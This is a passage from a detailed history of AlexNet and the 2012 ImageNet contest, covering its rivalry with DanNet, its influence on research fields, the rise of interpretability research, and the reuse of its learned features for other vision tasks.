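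Hsu gives the usual reply to Schmidhuber, that DanNet's data sets were smaller and its wins did not change computer vision. (Hsu places all four wins in 2011, but by Schmidhuber's dates two of them came in 2012.) Hsu, a curator at the Computer History Museum in California, wrote this history in March 2025 for the museum's release of AlexNet's source code. In 2020, Hsu first asked Krizhevsky about releasing the code, which Google owned because it had bought the company, and the negotiations took five years. Many programs called AlexNet were already online, but most are reconstructions from the paper, and the museum released the original 2012 version. Google was the museum's partner in the release and Hinton reviewed the text, so Hsu's account is not fully independent of the winners.

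The first half of the reply is well supported. Krizhevsky and colleagues note that until recently the usual labelled image datasets held only tens of thousands of images, and Malik recalled that vision researchers regarded the small standard datasets as toys. Traffic signs and written characters are also flat shapes with a standard form, so a sceptic could accept that a network recognised them well and still doubt that it could recognise a weasel in an ordinary photograph.

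Whether DanNet changed the field is harder to say because AlexNet followed so soon. DanNet's last win came about three weeks before the ImageNet results, and its CVPR paper less than three months before them, so nobody can know how much influence it would have had with more time. But its first two wins were more than a year old when the ImageNet results came out, and all five of SuperVision's rivals in the 2012 classification task still used Fisher vectors. That is some evidence for Hsu's view. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since DanNet was the first network of this kind to win image contests but AlexNet persuaded most vision researchers.

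### What publication records show

According to Hsu, almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards. Hsu gives no count. The published counts cover neighbouring fields and make the change look less abrupt.

Cardon and colleagues searched Web of Science, a database of scientific publications, and found 106,278 publications using phrases such as "artificial neural network" and "deep learning". They found another 65,522 using terms for symbolic AI, in which people program a machine with explicit rules and logic. They then compared how often researchers cited each group between 1935 and 2005. Researchers began citing the neural network publications more often in the mid-1990s, well before AlexNet and during the years that one of their interviewees called "a colossal winter".

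These findings are compatible because the comparison is between neural networks and expert systems or logic programming. In computer vision, neural networks competed with hand-designed features and support vector machines, which are not among the search terms for symbolic AI. The count can also include engineers who used small neural networks as a routine tool. Neural networks could therefore be common in science as a whole but unwelcome at CVPR. The comparison ends in 2005, so it does not cover the period after the contest.

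In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) followed individual researchers through the change. They identified all 5,359 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two main machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and tracked their papers at those conferences from 2003 to 2022.

For each researcher and year, Bao and colleagues measured persistence, which is how closely that year's papers resembled the researcher's earlier ones. They used a language model to convert each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for papers with similar content. They then compared the new papers with an equally large random sample of the old ones and repeated this 1,000 times. The persistence score is the average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who had studied a problem with older methods and then applied a deep network to it would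 get a lower score. The average score was 41.

They related this score to how many papers a researcher published in a year and how those papers ranked in citations among all papers from the same conference and year. Their statistical model compares each researcher with their own average, which removes stable differences in talent or seniority. It also removes changes that affected everyone in a given year, and adjusts for co-authors and previous results.

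Before 2013, persistence, meaning how close researchers stayed to their earlier work, had no detectable relation to citations. From 2013 on, a 10-point increase in persistence was associated with 0.28 more papers a year but a drop of about 1.8 percentile points in citation rank, roughly from the 50th percentile to the 48th. The effect on citations is small, and the whole model explains only about 3% of the variation in citation rank left after adjusting for person and year.

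Bao and colleagues conclude that previously successful researchers and established teams adapted more slowly. Their figures support this only in part. A researcher's persistence score was about 3 points higher after a year with one extra paper, but less than 1 point higher after a year with a citation rank 50 points higher, so the pattern is much stronger for productivity than for citations. Researchers also changed direction less in years when they had more co-authors or had worked with them before. But the model compares each researcher with themselves in other years, so it cannot show that the most productive researchers changed less than others. It also pools all 20 years, and the same pattern may have existed before deep learning.

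They also compared researchers by how close their papers before 2013 were to deep learning. Those somewhat closer than the median went on to publish 1.65 papers a year, against 1.50 for those somewhat further away. The closer group also changed direction slightly less, probably because they had less need to, though that difference could be due to chance.

LeCun, Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference devoted to deep learning, in 2013. Bao and colleagues extracted the ten most characteristic words from every abstract at ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. The words typical of ICLR became more common at the other two conferences over the following decade, and the topics of all three converged. Of these findings, this is the most direct evidence that machine learning moved towards deep learning.

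None of this evidence isolates the effect of AlexNet. Everyone in the data was exposed to the same events after 2012, so there is no unexposed group to compare them with. ICLR also began in the year that Bao and colleagues take as the start of the new period, and graphics cards kept getting faster. In the year-by-year estimates, the citation penalty was near zero from 2013 to 2015 and then grew, but it is clearly different from zero only in 2022. A slow effect of AlexNet would look like this, but so would an effect of later inventions such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

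Bao and colleagues say that they have not identified a causal effect, and their further checks give mixed results. Ranking each paper only against others on the same topic reduces the penalty by about a fifth. In 926 matched pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013, the more persistent researcher had a citation rank about one point lower, a difference that could easily be chance. Many researchers also stopped publishing at these conferences. Assuming that they kept their earlier citation ranks increases the penalty slightly, while assigning them all a rank of zero eliminates it. Bao and colleagues consider the rank of zero unrealistic, because researchers elsewhere continued to cite the leavers' older papers.

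Their data also come from machine learning conferences and leave out CVPR and the other vision conferences. The methods the contest teams used remain the clearest numerical record of the switch within computer vision, and the rest of the account has to rely on testimony.

### A change in what counted as success

Dotan and Milli (2020) argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that the 2012 ImageNet result also changed which tests researchers considered important, in a way that favoured the winning method.

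Dotan and Milli start from the fact that some methods gain more from extra data than others. Suppose method A has an error of 30% with a thousand training images and 25% with a million, while method B has 50% and 15%. A is better on the small set and B on the large one, so choosing a winner requires deciding how much data a test should provide. The same applies to computing power. Deep learning resembles method B with respect to both data and computing power. Dotan and Milli conclude that the ImageNet result cannot show that deep learning is simply better, because that claim assumes that tests with plenty of data and computing power are the ones that matter.

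Dotan and Milli note that when Li's group published ImageNet in 2009, critics asked why anyone would try to recognise thousands of objects when programs could not yet recognise one well. After 2012, many researchers took the value of large data sets for granted. Dotan and Milli also point out that DanNet's earlier wins had far less influence, so winning a contest was not enough by itself to change the field. They quote Krizhevsky and colleagues, who expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

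The choice has drawbacks that an error rate does not measure. If progress requires expensive hardware and huge datasets, large companies gain an advantage. Training uses more energy, and collecting data about people can threaten their privacy. Dotan and Milli add that judging methods by accuracy alone favours those whose decisions are hard to explain.

The early history of ImageNet counts against the strongest version of this argument. Li did not build the data set for neural networks, and the contest offered more than a million images from its first year. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, according to Understanding AI, and no deep network entered in either year. The supporters of hand-designed features had the same data as SuperVision and two more years of experience with the contest. Malik was a sceptic when he advised Hinton to get results on real-world data, so nobody had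 to adopt the standards of deep learning to see that SuperVision had won.

ImageNet had little prestige before 2012. CVPR accepted the 2009 paper only as a poster, and the second contest drew fewer entries than the first. Entries nearly tripled the year after SuperVision won. The surprising result gave researchers good reasons to take part, but their interest also made a test with a large data set central to the field.

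It is unclear whether deep learning needed large benchmarks to show its strengths. DanNet won its contests with data sets much smaller than ImageNet. R-CNN did well on PASCAL VOC, which is also small, but it relied on a network first trained on ImageNet.

Dotan and Milli cite an OpenAI analysis which found that the computing power used to train leading AI systems doubled about every two years before 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards. Yearly growth rose from a factor of 1.4 to about 11. Cheaper hardware and more investment could explain much of this increase without any change in how researchers judged success. Dotan and Milli reply that researchers with more computing power still have to decide whether to count its cost when they compare systems. Each AlexNet training run took less than a week on two gaming cards, so their concern about expensive hardware applies mainly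 to later systems. One remedy they mention is to report accuracy together with the computation it required.

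## Why researchers began to study the trained networks

By the end of 2013, groups in New York and Oxford had each published methods for finding out what a convolutional network had learned. The contest result was one reason for this work. Researchers had been trying to explain trained neural networks since the 1980s, but the result made convolutional networks the main tool of computer vision, so vision researchers took up the problem too. Public code then let many more of them work on it.

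### Small networks and extracted rules

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the paper that made backpropagation widely known, also explains how a trained network works. The researchers trained a small network to detect mirror symmetry. It received six inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to switch its output on if the second half mirrored the first, as in 101101. It had two hidden units between the inputs and the output. The table shows the input weights of one hidden unit and the sum it receives for two patterns.

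| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 | |
| Symmetric pattern | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Asymmetric pattern | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10.8 |

In one hidden unit, weights at mirrored positions are equal in size and opposite in sign, so every symmetric pattern adds up to zero. The sizes 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2 are roughly in the ratio 1:2:4, so the eight possible first halves give eight different sums, and only a half's mirror image can cancel its sum. The other hidden unit has almost the same weights with the signs reversed, so an asymmetric pattern always gives one of the two units a positive sum and turns it on. An active hidden unit suppresses the output. When both sums are zero, both hidden units stay off and the output comes on.

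This explanation is complete in the sense that it gives the right output for all 64 possible patterns and anyone can check it by hand. But the network has only 14 weights, while AlexNet has more than four million times as many.

Rumelhart and colleagues also trained a larger network on the family trees of 12 English and 12 Italian people. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", it had to name the relative. Six hidden units encoded the person, and the researchers describe the roles of only three, which they worked out from the weights. One mainly separated the English from the Italians, another recorded the generation, and a third recorded the branch of the family. The inputs contained none of these categories, because each person had their own input unit. To make the weights easier to interpret, the researchers had shrunk every weight by 0.2% after each update, so that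 only useful weights stayed large.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a history and survey of the field, calls the 1986 paper arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithm that a network's parts carry out. As networks grew, researchers wrote programs to convert them into something readable, such as if-then rules or decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of simple questions, such as whether a patient's temperature is above 38 degrees. The program in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) gave a network inputs, recorded its outputs, and built a decision tree that mostly gave the same outputs.

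Complaints from that period resemble later ones. Baron, in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, wrote that networks appear as "black boxes" whose decisions nobody can explain. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, noted that critics often faulted networks as hard for people to understand. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some means of explaining their decisions.

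Rule extraction, however, was poorly suited to image networks. A rule about temperature is understandable because temperature has a meaning by itself. AlexNet's input is 150,528 colour values, and a rule about the brightness of the 40,000th would explain very little, since the object could be anywhere in the picture. Mueller and colleagues add that larger networks produced too many rules for anyone to read, and they give this as the reason researchers turned to visualisation in the 2000s. In 2009, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues in Montreal published a way to compute an image that strongly activates a chosen unit.

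### A unit that responded to cats

The best-known study of a large image network's internals before AlexNet came from Google and Stanford. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion weights on one unlabeled frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network learned by encoding each image and reconstructing it from the code, with a penalty that kept most of the code inactive. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

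Le and colleagues wanted to know whether any single unit had come to respond to faces. The idea came from neuroscience, where some researchers believe the brain has cells, informally called "grandmother neurons", that respond to very specific things. They prepared 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 showed faces. For every unit in the network, they tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and measured how accurately each one separated faces from other images. They kept the unit and threshold with the highest accuracy, then repeated the search for cat faces and human bodies.

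| Classifier | Accuracy on faces | Accuracy on cats |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the same network before training | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as a filter | 74.0% | 67.8% |
| Best unit after training | 81.7% | 74.6% |

(The text of the paper gives 74.8% for the cat unit.)

The researchers searched through many units and thresholds on the test images themselves, which makes the best unit look more accurate than it is. They searched the untrained network in the same way, so its results show roughly how large this effect is. For cats, always answering "no" would have misjudged about 35% of the images. The best untrained unit was only about one percentage point more accurate than that, and training added almost nine more. The trained unit did learn something related to cats, but it was a weak detector that still misjudged about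 a quarter of the images.

The evidence for the face unit is stronger. When Le and colleagues removed every training image in which a standard program found a face and retrained the network, the accuracy of the best unit fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best image patch. The unit's response to faces therefore depended on faces in the training images.

The paper appeared before the 2012 contest, so researchers were already interested in what single units had learned before AlexNet. Unlike AlexNet, the paper's network was not convolutional, because it learned separate weights for each location in the image. Few other groups could have repeated the work, since training the network took 16,000 processor cores, while training AlexNet took two gaming graphics cards.

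### What AlexNet's makers looked at

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton devoted four paragraphs of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* to what their network had learned. They examined its first layer and its last hidden layer, but not the layers in between.

Most first-layer filters on one graphics card ignored colour, and most on the other responded to particular colours. This happened in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, although the two cards sometimes swapped roles. Krizhevsky and colleagues had not planned this division, and they attribute it to the limited connections between the cards. Their explanation is plausible because a filter in layer 2 takes input only from its own card, but they do not report varying the connections to test it. The repeated runs do show that the division was not a fluke, which filters from a single network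 could not have shown.

In the last hidden layer, each image produces a list of 4,096 activations. The researchers compared two images by computing the Euclidean distance between their lists, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For each of five test images, they displayed the six training images with the smallest distance. The training images closest to a picture of a dog or an elephant showed other dogs or elephants in various poses, even though the pictures were not similar pixel by pixel.

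The network therefore treated photographs with similar content as similar. An accurate classifier should do this to some extent, because its last layer computes the scores directly from these activations, and images with nearly the same activations get nearly the same scores. The comparison also does not show what made the activations similar for the elephant pictures, which could be the shape of the animal, its grey skin or the dry grass around it. Krizhevsky and colleagues were partly interested in a practical use, and suggested compressing the lists of activations into short codes for an image search engine.

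The makers of AlexNet also displayed the network's five guesses for eight test images and judged most of them reasonable. For a leopard, all the alternatives were other kinds of cat. All of these examples were illustrations rather than measurements, and they took up a small part of a paper whose main aim was accuracy, not explaining the network.

### Reasons given in 2013

A year later, in November 2013, Zeiler and Fergus first posted a paper whose main aim was understanding these networks. They wrote that there was still little insight into how the networks worked or why they did so well, and called this "deeply unsatisfactory" from a scientific standpoint. They also worried that without such understanding, developing better models comes down to trial and error.

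Vision researchers had reportedly rejected LeCun's paper for a similar lack of insight. Zeiler and Fergus instead accepted the networks and treated the objection as a research problem. They traced activations back to the pixels that caused them, used the resulting pictures to redesign AlexNet's first two layers, and lowered its error on the validation images from 18.1% to 16.5%.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (December 2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman gave a shorter reason. They wrote that convolutional networks were now "the architecture of choice" for large-scale image recognition, which made the question of what the networks had learned particularly relevant. They cited a paper on DanNet as well as one on AlexNet, so they did not credit the change to AlexNet alone.

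Introductions are written to persuade readers that a paper matters, so what the Oxford researchers did is better evidence of their motives than the reasons they gave there. Fourteen months after the Oxford team lost to SuperVision with hand-designed features, Simonyan and colleagues were explaining a network much like the one that had beaten it. They also used their method to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 contest, with an error of 46.4%, compared with 50.0% for the team's 2012 entry. They probably would not have studied such a network if SuperVision had finished in the middle of the field.

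Both groups built on methods from before the contest. Zeiler had helped develop the deconvnet, which runs a network's operations in reverse, to learn features from unlabelled images. The 2013 paper used it instead to examine a trained network. Simonyan and colleagues adapted the method that Erhan's group had published in 2009. Vision researchers could have applied these methods to other networks, but the contest gave them one they badly wanted to understand.

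### Public code and shared weights

It also helped that other groups could obtain such a network. In December 2012 Krizhevsky released cuda-convnet, a program for training convolutional networks on graphics cards, but it did not include a trained network. Anyone who wanted to study AlexNet therefore had to train a copy, and Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) warned in *Caffe* that replicating published results could take a researcher months.

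Many groups spent the spring and summer of 2013 modifying cuda-convnet to reproduce the contest result, according to the developers interviewed in Embedded Vision Alliance's *The Caffe Deep Learning Framework*. Yangqing Jia and Jeff Donahue succeeded at the University of California, Berkeley, and their group then published its code and the trained weights under the name DeCAF. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) wrote that they built the software "to facilitate the wide-spread analysis" of the network's features. They mainly wanted to reuse the features for other vision tasks, but the weights were also useful to people who wanted to study how the network worked. The program could process about 40 images a second on an ordinary eight-core computer without a graphics card.

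Caffe, a faster and more general program from the same group, followed in December 2013. It came with a trained version of AlexNet for non-commercial use, and from September 2014 an online collection called the Model Zoo let other groups share their trained networks too. By early 2016, Caffe's developers estimated that people had downloaded models from it tens or possibly hundreds of thousands of times. That estimate covers all uses, not only attempts to explain the networks.

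Shared weights made findings about a network's internals easier to check. Suppose one group trains a network and reports that unit 37 in layer 4 responds to dog faces. A second group that trains its own copy, starting from different random weights, has no reason to expect such a unit in the same place. If it finds none at all, the first group may have been wrong, or the two networks may have learned different things. If the first group shares its weights, the second can examine unit 37 directly.

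The disadvantage is that a finding may apply only to the copy everyone has. None of these copies was exactly AlexNet. DeCAF's top prediction was wrong on 42.9% of the validation images, compared with 40.7% for the original, probably because Donahue and colleagues left out the random colour changes during training. The network that Zeiler and Fergus visualised had full connections in layers that AlexNet divided between two graphics cards. Hsu reports that the original program stayed private until 2025.

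This research began with networks that the researchers trained themselves. Zeiler and Fergus trained theirs in 12 days on a single gaming card, with a program based on Krizhevsky's. Simonyan and colleagues trained theirs with cuda-convnet. Both groups needed public code and cheap hardware. Shared weights came too late to explain how the research began, but they can help to explain why it later spread, because researchers no longer had to train a network before they could study one.

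### Was 2012 a break with the past?

For Mueller and colleagues, the main change was that researchers began to share models. Before 2012, they write, researchers built a new model for each study, usually one that was easier to understand and that nobody else used. Afterwards, they increasingly worked with a common set of larger, more opaque models and studied what these had learned. The old methods of extracting rules did not scale to networks of this size, so researchers turned to faster methods such as visualisation.

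This account fits the years after 2013 well but dates the start of model sharing slightly too early. Mueller and colleagues write that AlexNet "was released" in 2012, but Krizhevsky released only the training program, and trained copies came from Berkeley the following year. Their history also includes pre-trained word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, which became common in language research soon after 2012. Image networks were therefore one part of a wider trend of sharing models.

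Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, stresses a different change. From the 1980s on, many researchers avoided opaque models and used ones designed to be understandable. One example is the generalized additive model, which might predict a person's income by adding up one curve for age, one for education and one for the year. Anyone can see from the age curve how age affects the prediction. Bau describes AlexNet as an "earthquake" for this tradition because it showed how much accuracy researchers could gain by giving up this kind of design. Explaining a model after training then became more urgent.

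Bau's contrast applies better to machine learning in general than to computer vision. SuperVision beat Fisher vector systems, which were already partly opaque, rather than additive models or decision trees. Bau also notes that opaque methods were outperforming decision trees in language modelling by the late 1990s. Vision researchers gave up something more limited after 2012, namely measurements whose meaning they knew.

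Bau is also a co-author of Mueller and colleagues' survey, so the two histories are not independent. Davis, Glenski and colleagues reached a similar view separately in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020). They write that researchers in the 2000s knew how systems such as product recommenders worked, and explained them mostly to persuade customers to accept them. After AlexNet, they argue, researchers were in the same position as the customers, because they did not know why their own networks worked or which changes would improve them. This account relies heavily on Zeiler and Fergus's paper, so it adds a second opinion more than new evidence.

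Little of this was arguably new. Researchers called neural networks black boxes in the 1990s, and the main methods of 2013 had forerunners from before the contest. Le and colleagues had already searched a huge network for meaningful units. Hinton, a co-author of the AlexNet paper, had helped interpret the weights of small networks in 1986. The contest did not start interpretability if the term means trying to explain what a neural network has learned.

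Most vision researchers did not use neural networks before 2012, so they had little reason to study how the networks worked. After the contest they switched to networks whose inner workings they did not understand. The contest is the most likely reason that so many of them faced this problem at the same time, though DanNet or some later network might have had the same effect within a few years.

### From image networks to language models

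If this is right, papers on explaining convolutional networks should have become much more common after 2013. This is hard to test because there is no good count of interpretability papers by both year and type of model. Each existing count covers only part of the field.

*On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) searched Web of Science for papers from 2000 to 2019 and found that their number grew exponentially, but it combines all kinds of network. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) sorts papers by the data they used. It found that images, text and tables were the most common, and that most heatmap explanations were for images. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) covers only language. Its search returned 14,676 papers, and a language model judged 2,009 of them relevant.

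The choice of search terms also matters. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" returned papers from outside AI, many of them medical, and that adding "neural networks" left out relevant papers that did not use that term. Neither Zeiler and Fergus nor Simonyan and colleagues used "mechanistic interpretability" in their titles, so searching for it would be a poor way to find the work that followed AlexNet.

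Surveys give a rough idea of when the field became established. Five years after the first papers, Zhang and Zhu (2018) filled a whole survey, *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, with work on convolutional networks. They divided it into six lines of research, including visualising a network's inner layers, finding its flaws, and building networks that are easier to understand. By then the field also had support from outside computer vision. Davis and colleagues point to an explainable AI programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced in August 2016, and to a European data protection law that took effect in 2018 and restricted some automated decisions that companies could not explain.

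Researchers moved to language models gradually. Mueller and colleagues describe visualisations of language networks from around 2015. The transformer arrived in 2017, and the first successful large language models based on it, such as BERT and GPT-2, followed within two years. These models clearly outperformed earlier ones, and nobody knew why. Many researchers responded with probing, in which they train a simple classifier to predict a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's activations. A 2020 study measured how much individual parts of a language model affect its output, and it made such measurements popular.

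In both computer vision and language processing, a new kind of model outperformed the older ones, its makers could not explain its success, and researchers then tried to find out what it had learned. The language case makes it more plausible that AlexNet's win helped cause the first wave of interpretability research. This evidence is limited because it is only one more case, and the language researchers had the image researchers' example to follow.

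*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, up from about 27 in 2024. It attributes the growth to large language models, because the pressure to understand models increases as they become larger and more important. The paper suggests that there could be 300 to 500 such papers a year by 2027, though this extrapolates from a very short period of growth.

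Convolutional networks are no longer at the centre of this work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of research since 2018, selected mainly papers on transformers and included other designs only where they were relevant to the methods. Some of the transformers it covers process images, and others control robots from camera images and written instructions. Research on image models has also continued. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites work on the image transformer inside CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. That work came from a 2025 CVPR workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision.

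## Reusing the learned features: other image tasks and brain recordings

At the 2012 workshop in Florence, sceptics asked whether AlexNet would help with anything besides the contest. Once researchers had a trained copy, they tested this by leaving its weights unchanged, giving it images from other collections, and using its inner activations to recognise birds, rooms and flowers. In 2014, neuroscientists used the same approach to predict the activity of neurons in monkeys' brains. These experiments also help explain what the layers had learned, because the activations can only be used for a new task if they contain the information it requires.

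### A simple predictor on frozen features

Frozen features are the activations of a trained network whose weights no longer change. A researcher runs images for a new task through the network, records the activations of one layer, and fits a simple predictor to them, usually a weighted sum. The researcher then tests the predictor on images not used to fit it.

Suppose a layer has two units, and the task is to tell kitchens from beaches.

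| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 minus unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Beach | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Beach | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The difference is negative for both kitchens and positive for both beaches. A new photograph with activations of 6 and 3 has a difference of 3, so the predictor labels it a beach. Only the last step used the labels "kitchen" and "beach". If the predictor is right about many new photographs, the activations must already have differed between the two kinds of scene.

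The predictor has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn to do the recognition itself. But a simple predictor can miss information. Suppose kitchens always give activations of (0, 0) or (1, 1), and beaches give (0, 1) or (1, 0). The two units together determine the scene, yet no weighted sum of their activations separates the two groups. A high score therefore shows that a layer contains the information in an accessible form, but the information may still be there when the score is low.

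### Objects, birds and scenes

Donahue and colleagues used the last layers of DeCAF, their copy of AlexNet, in this way. They compared the results with the best published systems on three collections of images.

| Task | Frozen features | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, 101 kinds of object | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds, bird species | 58.8% | 56.8% |
| SUN-397, 397 kinds of scene | 40.9% | 38.0% |

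The margins are only two or three percentage points, but the older systems were more elaborate. The Caltech-101 system combined five hand-designed features with a complex classifier, and the bird system located the parts of each bird. When Donahue and colleagues also added a part detector, their accuracy on birds rose to 65.0%.

The advantage was much larger when the training and test images came from different sources. In one experiment, the researchers trained the predictor on product photographs from Amazon and tested it on webcam pictures of the same kinds of object in an office. Accuracy was 52% with layer 6 of DeCAF and 11% with SURF, a hand-designed feature similar to SIFT. When the training pictures came from a good camera in the office, accuracy rose to 91% and 39%. The learned features were therefore less sensitive than SURF to a change of camera, although their accuracy was still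 much lower when the training pictures came from Amazon.

Zeiler and Fergus ran a similar test with their improved version of AlexNet, which has smaller first-layer filters. They froze layers 1 to 7 and trained only a new last layer. They also trained the same design from scratch on the new images, which shows how much training on ImageNet contributed. The table gives the accuracies of both networks on Caltech-256, a collection of images of 256 kinds of object.

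| Training images per category | Pre-trained on ImageNet | Best earlier method | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 65.7% | 40.5% | 9.0% |
| 30 | 70.6% | 48.0% | 22.5% |
| 45 | 72.7% | 51.9% | 31.2% |
| 60 | 74.2% | 55.2% | 38.8% |

On Caltech-256, the pre-trained network did better with six images per category than the earlier method did with 60. Zeiler and Fergus found that 243 of the dataset's 30,607 images were also in ImageNet, which could have inflated the result. They removed these images from the ImageNet training set and retrained their networks.

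The same network design did badly without ImageNet, so the design alone cannot explain the network's success. Sixty images per category amount to about 15,000 photographs, far too few to set tens of millions of weights. The older method worked better when only those photographs were available.

The network was trained on over a million extra labelled images that the systems it was compared with never used, which may make the comparison unfair. Zeiler and Fergus argue that the designers of older features also relied on outside images. For example, the settings of HOG, another hand-designed feature based on gradients, came from experiments on photographs of pedestrians. But those experiments fixed only a handful of settings, whereas training on ImageNet determined nearly every weight in the network. The results therefore show the value of features learned from a very large labelled collection,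 not of learned features in general.

### Accuracy from layer to layer

Zeiler and Fergus also trained a linear classifier on the features from each of several layers, using 30 training images per category for Caltech-101 and 60 for Caltech-256.

| Layer | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 24.6% |
| 2 | 66.2% | 39.6% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 46.0% |
| 4 | 76.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 86.2% | 65.6% |
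| 7 | 85.5% | 71.7% |

Each layer receives its input only from the layer before, so later layers cannot contain anything about the photograph that layer 1 lacks. The rise from 24.6% to 71.7% must therefore come from the later layers arranging the information so that a weighted sum can separate the categories. Max pooling may explain part of the jump at layer 5, since it follows that layer but not layers 3 and 4.

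On Caltech-256, Zeiler and Fergus got steadily better results as they used more layers, and the best results with all of them. On Caltech-101, layer 5 did as well as layer 7, which doesn't fit the steady improvement they describe. In Donahue and colleagues' network, layer 5 reached only 77.1% on Caltech-101, well below layer 6. The best layer evidently depends on the task and on details of the network and classifier.

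The features did less well on PASCAL VOC 2012. Zeiler and Fergus's network averaged 79.0% over the 20 categories, while the leading competition entry, an older system, averaged 82.2%. Their network was ahead in five categories, including birds and dogs. They suggest that its average may have been lower because PASCAL photographs show whole scenes, unlike most of ImageNet, and because the photographs often contain several objects, while their new last layer could predict only one category per image. In the same comparison, a convolutional network by Maxime Oquab and colleagues reached 82.8%, so transferred features could match the best older system when used with a more suitable classifier.

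### Tasks further from ImageNet

In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) tested features from OverFeat, a public network whose structure follows AlexNet's, on tasks that were gradually less like the one it was trained for. They fitted linear support vector machines to 4,096 activations from the network's first fully connected layer. In an augmented version, they added cropped, rotated and mirrored copies of each image and rescaled the activations.

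The table gives accuracy for scenes, birds and flowers, and mean average precision for the other two tasks. Mean average precision is high when a system ranks images that have a property above those that do not.

| Task | Frozen features | Augmented version | Best system without a convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in PASCAL VOC 2007 | 73.9 | 77.2 | 71.1 |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | 58.4 | 69.0 | 64.0 |
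| 200 species of bird | 53.3 | 61.8 | 56.8 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 74.7 | 86.8 | 80.7 |
| Attributes of people, such as "has glasses" | 70.8 | 73.0 | 69.9 |

The plain features scored lower than the best older system on scenes, birds and flowers, and scored higher only with the additions. The older scores came from earlier papers, so the comparison does not show how much similar additions would have helped those systems. On the other hand, the older bird systems had extra help from marked body parts, and most of the older flower systems from outlines that separate the flower from its background.

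Razavian and colleagues expected the network to perform worst on retrieval, in which a system finds other photographs of the same building or object. The system compares two images without a classifier, by measuring the distance between their lists of activations. Even with the additions and a search over parts of each image, the features scored 68.0 on buildings in Oxford, compared with 81.7 for the best older method. They also scored lower on sculptures, 42.3 to 45.4, but slightly higher on Paris landmarks, holiday photographs and household items.

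The network may have done badly because the Oxford buildings look much alike. ImageNet training rewards a network for giving every church the same label, so training does little to preserve the details that distinguish one church from another. But the best older method also used much longer lists of numbers, and Razavian and colleagues stress that their method did well for the length of its lists.

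### Finding objects with R-CNN

In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) used R-CNN to test the features on finding objects in a picture, the example the sceptics had given.

R-CNN uses an existing program to propose about 2,000 regions of a photograph that might contain an object. It stretches or squeezes each region to the size AlexNet requires, runs it through a copy of AlexNet, and records 4,096 activations. A separate linear classifier for each category then scores every region. If two regions overlap heavily, R-CNN keeps only the one with the higher score.

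Girshick and colleagues first tested frozen features. They then fine-tuned the whole network, continuing its training on regions from PASCAL images, and tested it again. The table gives mean average precision on PASCAL VOC 2007, where the score now depends on finding the right box as well as the right label.

| Layer used | Frozen | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 5, after pooling | 44.2 | 47.3 |
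| 6 | 46.2 | 53.1 |
| 7 | 44.7 | 54.2 |

A leading detector based on HOG scored 33.7, far below even the frozen features. Before fine-tuning, layer 5 did nearly as well as layers 6 and 7, which fits the finding that removing the fully connected layers does limited damage. Fine-tuning added 3.1 points for layer 5 but 9.5 for layer 7. Girshick and colleagues conclude that the convolutional features are general, and that fine-tuning mostly trains the later layers to combine them for the new task.

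R-CNN also comes close to an experiment missing from the AlexNet ablations, in which only the features change. On PASCAL VOC 2010 it scored 53.7, while an older system with the same region proposals and features similar to SIFT scored 35.1. The two systems also used different kinds of support vector machine, and R-CNN's score includes fine-tuning and a final step that adjusts the boxes. Without that step R-CNN scored 50.2, still 15 points higher. Fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because R-CNN's features also led on VOC 2007 without it.

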